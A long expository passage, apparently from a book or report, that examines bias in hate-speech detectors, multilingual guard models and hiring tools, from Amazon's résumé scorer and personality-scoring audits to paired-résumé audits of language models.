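Correcting about an eighth of the labels worked better than any tested method that kept the original labels, which suggests label bias was a substantial part of the problem. But most of the gap between Black and white authors remained. The automatic correction may have missed many bad labels, the model may add bias of its own, and the two groups' tweets may differ in content, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

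The right fix therefore depends on where the bias came from. Relabelling the Wikipedia comments would have done little to correct the bias against the word "gay", because most of the comments containing it really were toxic. Adding more harmless tweets in African American English would do little if labellers then marked them as offensive.

### Sentences that share a word but not a meaning

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to test whether a detector reacts to particular words or to how a sentence uses them. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then used the interviewees' complaints and earlier research to write 29 tests with 3,728 short constructed cases. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. For example, the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights"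 shares the word "queer" with the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you".

They tested two BERT models, trained on the two Twitter collections Sap and colleagues had used, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each got right.

| Kind of case | BERT, smaller collection | BERT, larger collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
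| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Denials, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja missed 91% of the hateful cases, and it did well on denials only because it flagged almost nothing. But like the other three systems, it wrongly flagged most of the reclaimed slurs, so it could flag a harmless use of a slur and miss an open call for violence.

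The good results on swearing show that these systems could learn that a word has several uses. They had presumably seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few reclaimed slurs. The test included only 81 reclaimed-slur cases, covering five words, and results varied greatly between the words. Perspective got every case wrong for three of the slurs but 73% of cases right for a fourth.

The models also protected some groups less well than others. The BERT model trained on the smaller collection got 35% of the cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% of otherwise identical cases about six other groups. The model trained on the larger collection did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37% right.

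The strongest language models now handle most of these English cases, as GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score on HateCheck shows, but smaller models may still react to identity words. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two freely downloadable language models requests on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the request was phrased in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were more negative in tone. The drop in refusals is the opposite of how the 2019 detectors reacted to dialect, though those detectors were moderating users rather than answering them. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect phrases with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

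### The same test in eleven languages

Native speakers wrote or checked similar cases in ten other languages for Multilingual HateCheck. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used both suites to test five openly available systems. These were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message is safe. The guard models were two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

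The researchers chose two kinds of sentence that a system cannot tell apart by looking for bad words. The harmless ones mention a group, deny a hateful statement, quote hate to condemn it or contain swearing. The hateful ones, about 140 per language, contain no slur, swear word or explicit insult. One example is a statement that some group belongs in a zoo.

Each system's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was compared with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUC is based on their full ranking of the sentences, while people had to answer yes or no.

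The systems did reliably worse than native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points, in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The table shows the guard models' results in five of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
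| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The four exceptions are PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. The French annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful, so the standard there was low and the labels are open to dispute.

Larger models detected hate speech better in most languages, but not in Arabic and romanised Hindi, where improvement was most needed. AUC in those two languages stayed close to chance, even though PolyGuard's developers had trained the model on both. Across the other nine languages, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi.

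The word list flagged none of the Hindi sentences, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the sentences. Its false positive rate of zero for Hindi is therefore misleading on its own.

Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst language. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. The actual gaps in missed hate were far larger than chance would produce. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap was 69 points, compared with 24 expected by chance.

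The guard models are designed to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, which may explain why they flagged some of the harmless sentences. The sentences are also artificial, and none of the systems is close to the strongest models of late 2026. But a platform that has to check every post may well choose a small, cheap model. The test also leaves out languages with very little training data, where results could be worse.

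### Do both errors have the same cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless speech and miss abuse because they judge a message by its words and not by what it does. They have a commercial interest in this view. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. The researchers did not test any Tuteliq product, and they have published their code and results.

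The word list fits their argument best. In languages where it recognised more words, it flagged more harmless sentences and missed less hate. The correlation between the two error rates across languages was −0.91. Much of the hate it caught contained words such as "gay" or "black", which also caused its false positives.

They also cite a 2022 study which found that data labellers with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. This is good evidence that both errors can have one source, but that source is the labellers' judgement, not the system's attention to words.

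The evidence that both errors affect the same group most is weaker. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues present Arabic as subject to both failures. But the share of harmless sentences flagged ranged only from 57% to 69% across languages, and by the researchers' own calculation chance alone would produce a gap that large. PolyGuard clearly protected Arabic speakers less than speakers of most other languages, but the test does not show that it silenced them more.

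A low AUC also does not show why a system failed. It might react to the wrong words, or it might have learned too little Arabic. The failures earlier in this section had different causes: an unbalanced collection for "gay", labellers' judgements for African American English, and probably a lack of good examples for Arabic. In all three cases the system judged words rather than what the message did, but a developer needs to know the cause to repair the system.

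The researchers argue that a system designed to recognise behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would do better and treat languages more equally. This is the more ambitious half of their argument and the half that would favour their company's approach, but they did not test it. They say that nobody has yet made the necessary test sets for grooming, coercion or scams.

### When no threshold helps

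An operator who learns that a detector treats one group badly may want to set a different threshold for that group. Whether this works depends on how the scores are wrong. Suppose a detector gives these scores to six comments in each of two dialects:

| | Harmless comments | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Dialect B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 |

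The next table shows the errors at three thresholds.

| Threshold | A: harmless flagged | A: hateful missed | B: harmless flagged | B: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.85 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags every harmless comment in dialect A, but only because its scores for that dialect are too high overall. It still scores every abusive comment above every harmless one, so raising the threshold to 0.65 removes all the errors. In dialect B, it scores some harmless comments above some abusive ones. At 0.65, speakers of B face both errors, with harmless comments flagged and abuse missed, and no other threshold can reduce one error without increasing the other.

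B's AUC is 5/9, or 0.56, about the same as the guard models' AUC in Arabic. A platform could choose which error Arabic speakers suffer more often, but to reduce both it would need a better detector or people who read Arabic.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures that compare different groups' scores without fixing a threshold, which helps distinguish the two situations. Even in dialect A's case, separate thresholds require the operator to work out which group a comment belongs to. This is usually easy for a language, but for a dialect it means guessing something close to the writer's race and treating people differently because of the guess.

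### From wrong scores to harm

The effect of a wrong score depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes comments that score above a threshold, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead check the highest-scoring comments first before publication, harmless comments containing the word might appear sooner than others.

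None of the tests described in this section measured how many posts a large platform wrongly removed, though some came close to real use. One study, cited by Sabadin and colleagues, ran a widely used toxicity-scoring service on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The service rated many of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored playful insults between friends as real ones. To estimate how many people were silenced, researchers would need platforms to publish their error rates by language and dialect, and what they did about the posts they flagged.

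Missed abuse can have much worse consequences. In Myanmar, about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook in 2018, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). That year a United Nations mission concluded that the country's security forces had committed serious international crimes, and its report prominently discussed the use of Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims and the Rohingya minority.

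Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to assess Facebook's part in this, and BSR kept editorial control of the resulting *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Warofka's *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), written for Facebook, accepted the conclusion that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised BSR's assessment for avoiding difficult questions that the UN mission had raised.

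Amnesty International (2023) concluded that Meta had contributed to serious human rights abuses against Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, which lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. It found that Meta did so by failing to curb posts that advocated hatred and violence, and through the algorithms that decide what users see. Amnesty International UK's *Ethiopia* links the company's failures to the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor.

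Sabadin and colleagues cite both countries as examples of what happens when systems serve a language badly. That is plausible, but at least three different failures could leave a dangerous post online and widely seen:

- The software does not recognise the post as abuse. A better detector would help.
- Users report the post, but the company has too few moderators who can read it. A better detector would help only if the company trusted it to remove posts by itself.
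- The ranking algorithm shows the post to many people before anyone has judged it. Changing the ranking would reduce the harm even if detection stayed the same.

The conclusion that Facebook had not done enough in Myanmar covers the company's whole effort, and Warofka's list of improvements includes people and partnerships as well as technology. On Ethiopia, Amnesty criticized how the algorithms spread posts, which is a separate issue from whether software could detect them. Addis Standard also reports that civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned Meta about the danger, so the company did not need a classifier to learn of the problem. A more accurate classifier would not by itself have made Meta act on those warnings.

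## How hiring tools learn to discriminate

Amazon's experimental résumé scorer gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", because of a pattern in the examples it had learned from. Jigsaw's early toxicity detector treated text containing the word "gay" in much the same way.

### What happened at Amazon

Dastin based his account on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said Amazon began building programs in 2014 to review résumés. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could search the web for candidates worth recruiting. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. One source said the hope was to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people.

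Amazon's models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to skills most applicants listed, such as programming languages. According to one source, they favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

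Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. By early 2017 executives had lost hope and disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and gave almost random results.

The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon declined to comment in an earlier version of Dastin's report. It later said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Both accounts could be true if recruiters used the ratings to find people to approach and not to judge applicants.

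Dastin's report doesn't give the size of the penalty or identify any woman who lost a job because of it. The case is therefore good evidence that a résumé scorer can learn to mark women down, but weak evidence about how much harm this one did. One source said Amazon still used a much reduced version after closing the project, for chores such as deleting duplicate profiles. Another said a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

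### Why deleting a word is not enough

A proxy is a feature that stands in for another. A women's college is a strong proxy for sex, because nearly all of its graduates are women. The verb "executed" is a weak proxy, because many women use it and many men do not.

Suppose developers delete "women's" from a scorer's vocabulary, but some other feature still costs a candidate one star. It appears in 60% of women's résumés and 5% of men's. The average losses are

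women: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 stars

men: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 stars

so women score 0.55 stars lower on average, even if they are just as well qualified. The scorer has no record of anyone's sex and would give a man and a woman with identical résumés the same score.

The loss varies from person to person, which the average doesn't show. Four in ten women lose nothing, and one man in twenty loses a full star. If the employer interviews everyone with at least four stars, then among candidates who would have had 4.5 stars without the penalty, 95% of the men get an interview but only 40% of the women. The penalty doesn't change the decision for candidates who would have had three stars or five.

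Deleting a feature and retraining can also push its influence onto others. Suppose half of all past candidates were women, and past recruiters rated them one star below equally qualified men. A model that could use sex would learn to subtract one star from every woman. Without that information, it can use only the feature above. Women make up

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%

of the candidates who have the feature and

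0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 30%

of those who do not. The average past penalty was therefore 0.92 stars among candidates with the feature and 0.30 among the rest. To match the old ratings as closely as it can, the model subtracts the difference, about 0.63 stars, from anyone with the feature. Women then score about a third of a star lower than equally qualified men. Deleting sex has removed two thirds of the original gap, and a single proxy has preserved the rest. A model with 50,000 terms can combine many weak proxies and preserve more.

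Deleting every feature that is more common among women would be a poor solution, since some of those features matter for the job. A nursing degree is more common among women, but a hospital needs to consider it when hiring nurses.

In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) examined vendors' claims that removing gender and race from their systems makes hiring fairer, and found them misleading. The worked example shows how an employer can know that gender and race were removed from the input and still know little about the scores.

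### Was this brittleness?

The Amazon tool looks brittle in one way. Adding "women's" before "chess club captain" should not change an engineer's rating, and a system that understood its task, in the practical sense defined earlier, would ignore the added word.

But brittle systems fail on data unlike their training data, and this model learned the penalty from its training data, so the penalty is better described as an accurate copy of a bad hiring record. If Amazon's recruiters had favoured men, the penalty would have counted as correct in a test on held-out résumés from the same ten years, and making the model more accurate on that test would have made it discriminate more consistently. Its near-random recommendations also suggest that it did not do well even on familiar résumés.

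A male majority in the hiring record does not by itself teach a model to prefer men, so it is less clear than most retellings suggest how the record led the model to penalize the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and the company hired 10% of each. A model trained to predict who was hired would have no reason to penalize the word. It would learn to do so if the company had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women.

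A model that instead looks for résumés resembling those of current engineers marks down whatever is rare among them, even if every past hiring decision was fair. Goodman explains the case this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended the two women's colleges. It is unclear from Dastin's account which kind of model Amazon built.

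Hiring tools can discriminate through at least three faults, and each needs its own test and repair.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased record, learned well | Recruiters underrated women, and the tool copies them | Compare scores with how people later did the job | Better labels, or a different target |
| Too few examples of a group | Speech software has rarely processed deaf people's speech | Measure errors separately for the group | More examples from the group |
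| Reliance on irrelevant cues | A bookshelf in the background raises a score | Change only the cue and score again | Training data in which the cue predicts nothing |

As with biased labels on tweets, adding more women's résumés to the training data would not help if recruiters had rated them just as unfairly. Comparing the tool's scores with job performance could also miss the bias, since the managers who rate performance may share the recruiters' prejudice.

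A hiring tool can rely on irrelevant cues and also reproduce bias from past hiring. A model that prefers résumés containing the word "executed" is relying on an irrelevant cue, but it may have learned that preference from biased hiring records. Other irrelevant cues have no connection with any group, so a tool that relies on them is arbitrary but doesn't favour men or women.

### Scores that changed with irrelevant cues

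Some hiring tools claim to infer a candidate's personality. Their scores are hard to verify because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. An auditor can still check whether a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues audited Crystal and Humantic AI, two commercial programs that scored personality from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, 89 of whom supplied a résumé. Both programs rated people on the four traits of a test called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI called calculativeness). DiSC's own website advised against using the test to screen job applicants.

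The researchers scored two versions of each person's material and compared the order in which the program ranked the candidates. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. This form of the formula applies when there are no ties. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. If five candidates keep their order except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Rhea and colleagues required at least 0.90, a minimum that a standard textbook on psychological testing recommends for decisions about individuals.

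The table shows the range of correlations across traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the résumé was scored again a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

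File format is the clearest case of an irrelevant cue. For two people, Crystal's steadiness score was about 30 when the researchers submitted the résumé as plain text and about 60 when they submitted it as a PDF. For two others, the PDF scored about half as high as the plain text. Humantic AI passed an easier version of this test, which compared a PDF with a Word document.

Some of the other changes were less trivial. People write different things on LinkedIn and on a résumé, and they may update a profile over eight months. But both programs let employers rank candidates scored from résumés against candidates scored from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the source hardly matters. The researchers also added the LinkedIn links about four months after scoring the original résumés, so the delay may explain a small part of that result.

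Humantic AI's results also had a stranger cause. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the program permanently connected the two. When the researchers then submitted pages that were blank except for the email address, the program returned the personality it had found for the linked profile. It once connected a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

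These results don't show that Crystal favoured a group. Its median scores barely moved between formats, so a PDF helped some people and hurt others. The audit covered a small and unusual set of candidates and did not follow any of them into a hiring decision. Even stable scores would not necessarily have been valid, because a program that gave each person random scores once and repeated them every time would pass all of these tests.

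An irrelevant cue becomes discriminatory when it is more common in one group. In February 2021, Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, published an experiment that raised this worry. Its journalists tested software from the Munich company Retorio that inferred personality from video interviews. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes the method. The team produced several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style in different outfits, and video producers altered recordings of a varied group of people.

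Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* *to AI* reported what happened to the scores:

- Glasses made the actress seem less conscientious, and a headscarf made her seem much less neurotic.
- When the producers darkened a video of a Black woman, she scored as less agreeable and more neurotic.
- A bookshelf or a picture behind an Asian man made him seem much more conscientious and much less neurotic than a plain wall did.
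- Changes to the sound had little effect, although the assessment was supposed to use it.

An actress cannot repeat a performance exactly, so small differences in her scores between outfits could come from her delivery. The altered recordings avoid this problem because the person's words and movements stay the same. The headscarf improved a score, so the results do not show a simple bias against women who wear one. Poor lighting is more worrying because it could put candidates with cheap cameras or dark rooms at a disadvantage.

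Retorio replied that such factors also count in an ordinary job interview. That is probably true of many interviewers, but it undercuts the main reason to buy the software, since vendors advertised such tools as more objective than recruiters. Co-founder Christoph Hohenberger also told MIT Technology Review that the software assisted people and did not filter candidates automatically.

In 2022, students at Cambridge built a simple imitation of such tools to show how the problem arises. One of them, Euan Ong, said in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) that models trained to predict personality from images often pick up accidental connections with properties such as brightness. This is the same kind of shortcut learning as in the X-ray marker example.

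For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job through two such tools. One of them, Curious Thing, interviewed her by phone and scored her English competence at 8.5 out of 9 when she answered normally. When she instead answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, it gave her 6 out of 9. She tried again in German and got the same score.

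She read the same article to MyInterview, a video tool. It rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited. It transcribed her German as English nonsense that began "So humidity is desk a beat-up". A psychologist working with MyInterview explained that the software had inferred her personality from her voice rather than her words. Fred Oswald, who studies hiring at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation is not a reliable sign of personality.

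German is also an unusual input for software built to interview people in English. Curious Thing's co-founder Han Xu said that nobody had tested the system in German before. That explains why the developers missed the problem, but an English test should give a low score, or no score, to someone who speaks no English. It is hard to say how much of the 6 reflected anything she did without knowing what silence or gibberish would have scored. The magazine's experiment involved one speaker, and Schellmann was also one of Rhea's co-authors, so the two investigations were not entirely independent.

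These audits tested products from 2020 and 2021, so they cannot show how current versions behave. Retorio now describes its product as a training platform, although its website still mentions screening video applications.

The method of changing one thing and scoring again has lasted longer than the products. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used language models to write 100 fictional résumés and then nine variants with an added signal of, for example, sex, age or disability. The program they tested turns a résumé and a job description into vectors, a and b, and ranks candidates by

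cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The added signals moved candidates' scores, and their chances of staying on the shortlist, by no more than the researchers had decided to tolerate. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them even for the neutral résumés. When many candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can move someone several places.

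Most of these researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with an interest in such software, and they present the data as an example of the method. Like audits that change only the name on a résumé, the method detects reactions only to the signals that testers insert. Amazon's edited programs might have passed a test that added "women's" to résumés and still favored résumés containing "executed". Finding such proxies requires comparing the scores of real women and men who are equally qualified.

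### A deaf applicant's video interview

Adding a line about disability to a written résumé also wouldn't test software that listens to candidates. Such software first transcribes their speech, and the recordings it learned from probably include little speech from deaf people.

A group can be rare in the training data without being harmed by it. In a thesis on hiring tests, Hilliard (2025) found that well-trained scoring algorithms also worked for neurodivergent people, a group that includes autistic people, without producing biased outcomes. Rarity matters most when the group's inputs differ in the features the system relies on. Speech recognition, for example, relies on pronunciation, and many deaf people pronounce words differently.

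On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Justice and two other partners filed complaints against the financial software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video-interview platform (Public Justice, 2025). They filed with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of an Intuit employee identified as D.K., a deaf Native American woman who belongs to the Pawnee people.

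According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. had worked for Intuit during every tax season since late 2019 and received a bonus each year. For three seasons she had led a team that helped tax advisers with difficult questions. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager, and in June 2024 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions.

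The platform played its questions in a recorded voice. D.K. asked for a professional captioner, and Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in the software. When she started the interview, she found no subtitle option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which contained mistakes, especially with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. A later email included advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

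The complaint also argues that HireVue's AI probably scored her unfairly. It describes one program that transcribes a candidate's answers, another that interprets the transcript, and a third that scores the result. It cites a 2024 study in which speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If errors were independent, only one three-word phrase in eight would be transcribed correctly, and the later programs would interpret and score sentences the candidate never said.

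The best evidence that software misheard D.K. herself comes from an earlier job at Intuit. A program there measured how closely employees followed a script on the phone, and it wrongly marked her as departing from the script because it could not recognise all her words. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of correcting the measure.

The evidence about the interview is weaker. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback. The complaint says only that she "likely" received a lower score. It alleges that the people Intuit promoted were not deaf or Indigenous "upon information and belief", which means the filer believes this but cannot yet prove it. An employer could also use HireVue without using its AI. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2021), HireVue pointed out that most of its customers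 did not use the AI-based assessments, and the retailer Target said that its own employees watched and evaluated the videos.

Both companies rejected the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in this interview.

If HireVue is right, poor recognition of the candidate's speech cannot explain the rejection, and the case does not show an AI scorer failing because it had too few examples of deaf speech. The complaint about captions would remain, because a candidate who misunderstands a badly captioned question may miss the point in her answer, and a human reviewer could mark her down for that just as software could. Better training data for the scorer would not solve that problem, but a human captioner might have.

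## Language models as résumé screeners

Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer looked for about 50,000 terms, so it could mark down the word "women's" regardless of context. A large language model can compare a whole résumé with the job advertisement and write out reasons for its verdict. Castleman, Shen and colleagues suspect in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that many employers use general-purpose models this way without adapting them to the task, though reliable figures do not exist.

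Language models could avoid the faults of screeners that counted words, because they read résumés better. But these models learned from human writing, including its prejudices, and their developers then trained them further to avoid biased answers. These two stages of training could bias hiring decisions in opposite directions.

### What a paired-résumé audit measures

In a paired-résumé audit, researchers submit two applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

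For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues take a figure of 1.6 points from the same experiment, which compares applicants for the same kind of job at the same employer. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so some employers showed almost no gap and others about twice the average.

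Software is easier to audit than people. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experiments vary other details at random and compare averages. Researchers can test a language model with the same résumé under both names because it has no memory of the first test.

The method has a limit with either kind of judge, because a name can also suggest a person's income, education or citizenship.

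### A stark result from 2024

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early audit of language models, found a strong preference for white-sounding names. Wilson and Caliskan added names to more than 500 public résumés and used three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, to find the résumés closest to each job description. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Résumés with Black men's names did worst and were at a disadvantage to those of other groups in up to 100% of tests.

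These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates. Three models and nine occupations make 27 combinations, so the two figures probably represent 23 and 3 of them. They do not measure the size of the advantage, which can be small and still be statistically significant.

The result also depended on details of the set-up. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. Using a different rule to match names by how common they are could change whether Black or white names came out ahead in most tests. An embedding model only measures how similar two texts are, so these results may not hold for a chatbot that an employer asks for a decision.

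### The bias that changed direction

Gao and colleagues asked 14 chat models whether to offer job candidates a phone interview. They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and built four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Within each pair, only the name differed. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no.

A pair affects the result only if its two candidates get different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named one does, and n the number of all pairs, then

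gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, the gap was 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024), almost the same as the overall gap among human employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. The largest reversal, 3.01 percentage points, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

The table gives five of the models. Positive numbers favour white or male candidates.

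| Model | White minus Black, points | Male minus female, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps below 0.4 points could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap in the study, 5.80 points in favour of women.

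Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. This fits the results for OpenAI's models, which favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and favoured neither in 2026. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and their evidence for the earlier bias towards white names comes from a single model. Denying an applicant an interview over a white-sounding name is as unfair as denying one over a Black-sounding name.

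The gap also doesn't measure how often the name changed a model's answer. A model could change its answer because of the name for thousands of applicants and still have a gap of zero, if the changes favoured each group equally often. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By the formula, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-named candidate and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of them cancel out in the average. Even the steadiest of the later models, Gemma 4 31B, changed its answer in 547 pairs. Some of these changes may be noise, because a model's answers can vary between runs even when it is set to give its most probable answer, but the rest are brittleness.

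### Why other audits disagree

This audit used structured profiles of candidates, not résumés written by people. Every model received the same short instruction and each posting's employer, job title, location and date, but no list of requirements. Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models.

Employers write their own instructions for the model and often describe their company, which can greatly affect the screening results. A 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, summarised in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

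Three other audits from 2026 reached different results. Keita and colleagues studied salary estimates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues) used résumés in the standard Japanese format, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran) tested five newer models in several ways.

| Audit | What differed between candidates | What the model produced | Who came out ahead |
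|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | White and male names with GPT-3.5, then mostly the reverse or neither |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | First name | Score from 1 to 10 | Women, by 0.16 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | Salary estimate | Men, by 1% to 3% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | Nobody, after correction for the number of tests |

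Bias against women may not fully explain the salary result, because the two versions of each résumé differed in more than gender. The women's versions used words like "empathetic" and the men's used words like "decisive". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Most of the models, including GPT-3.5, were old.

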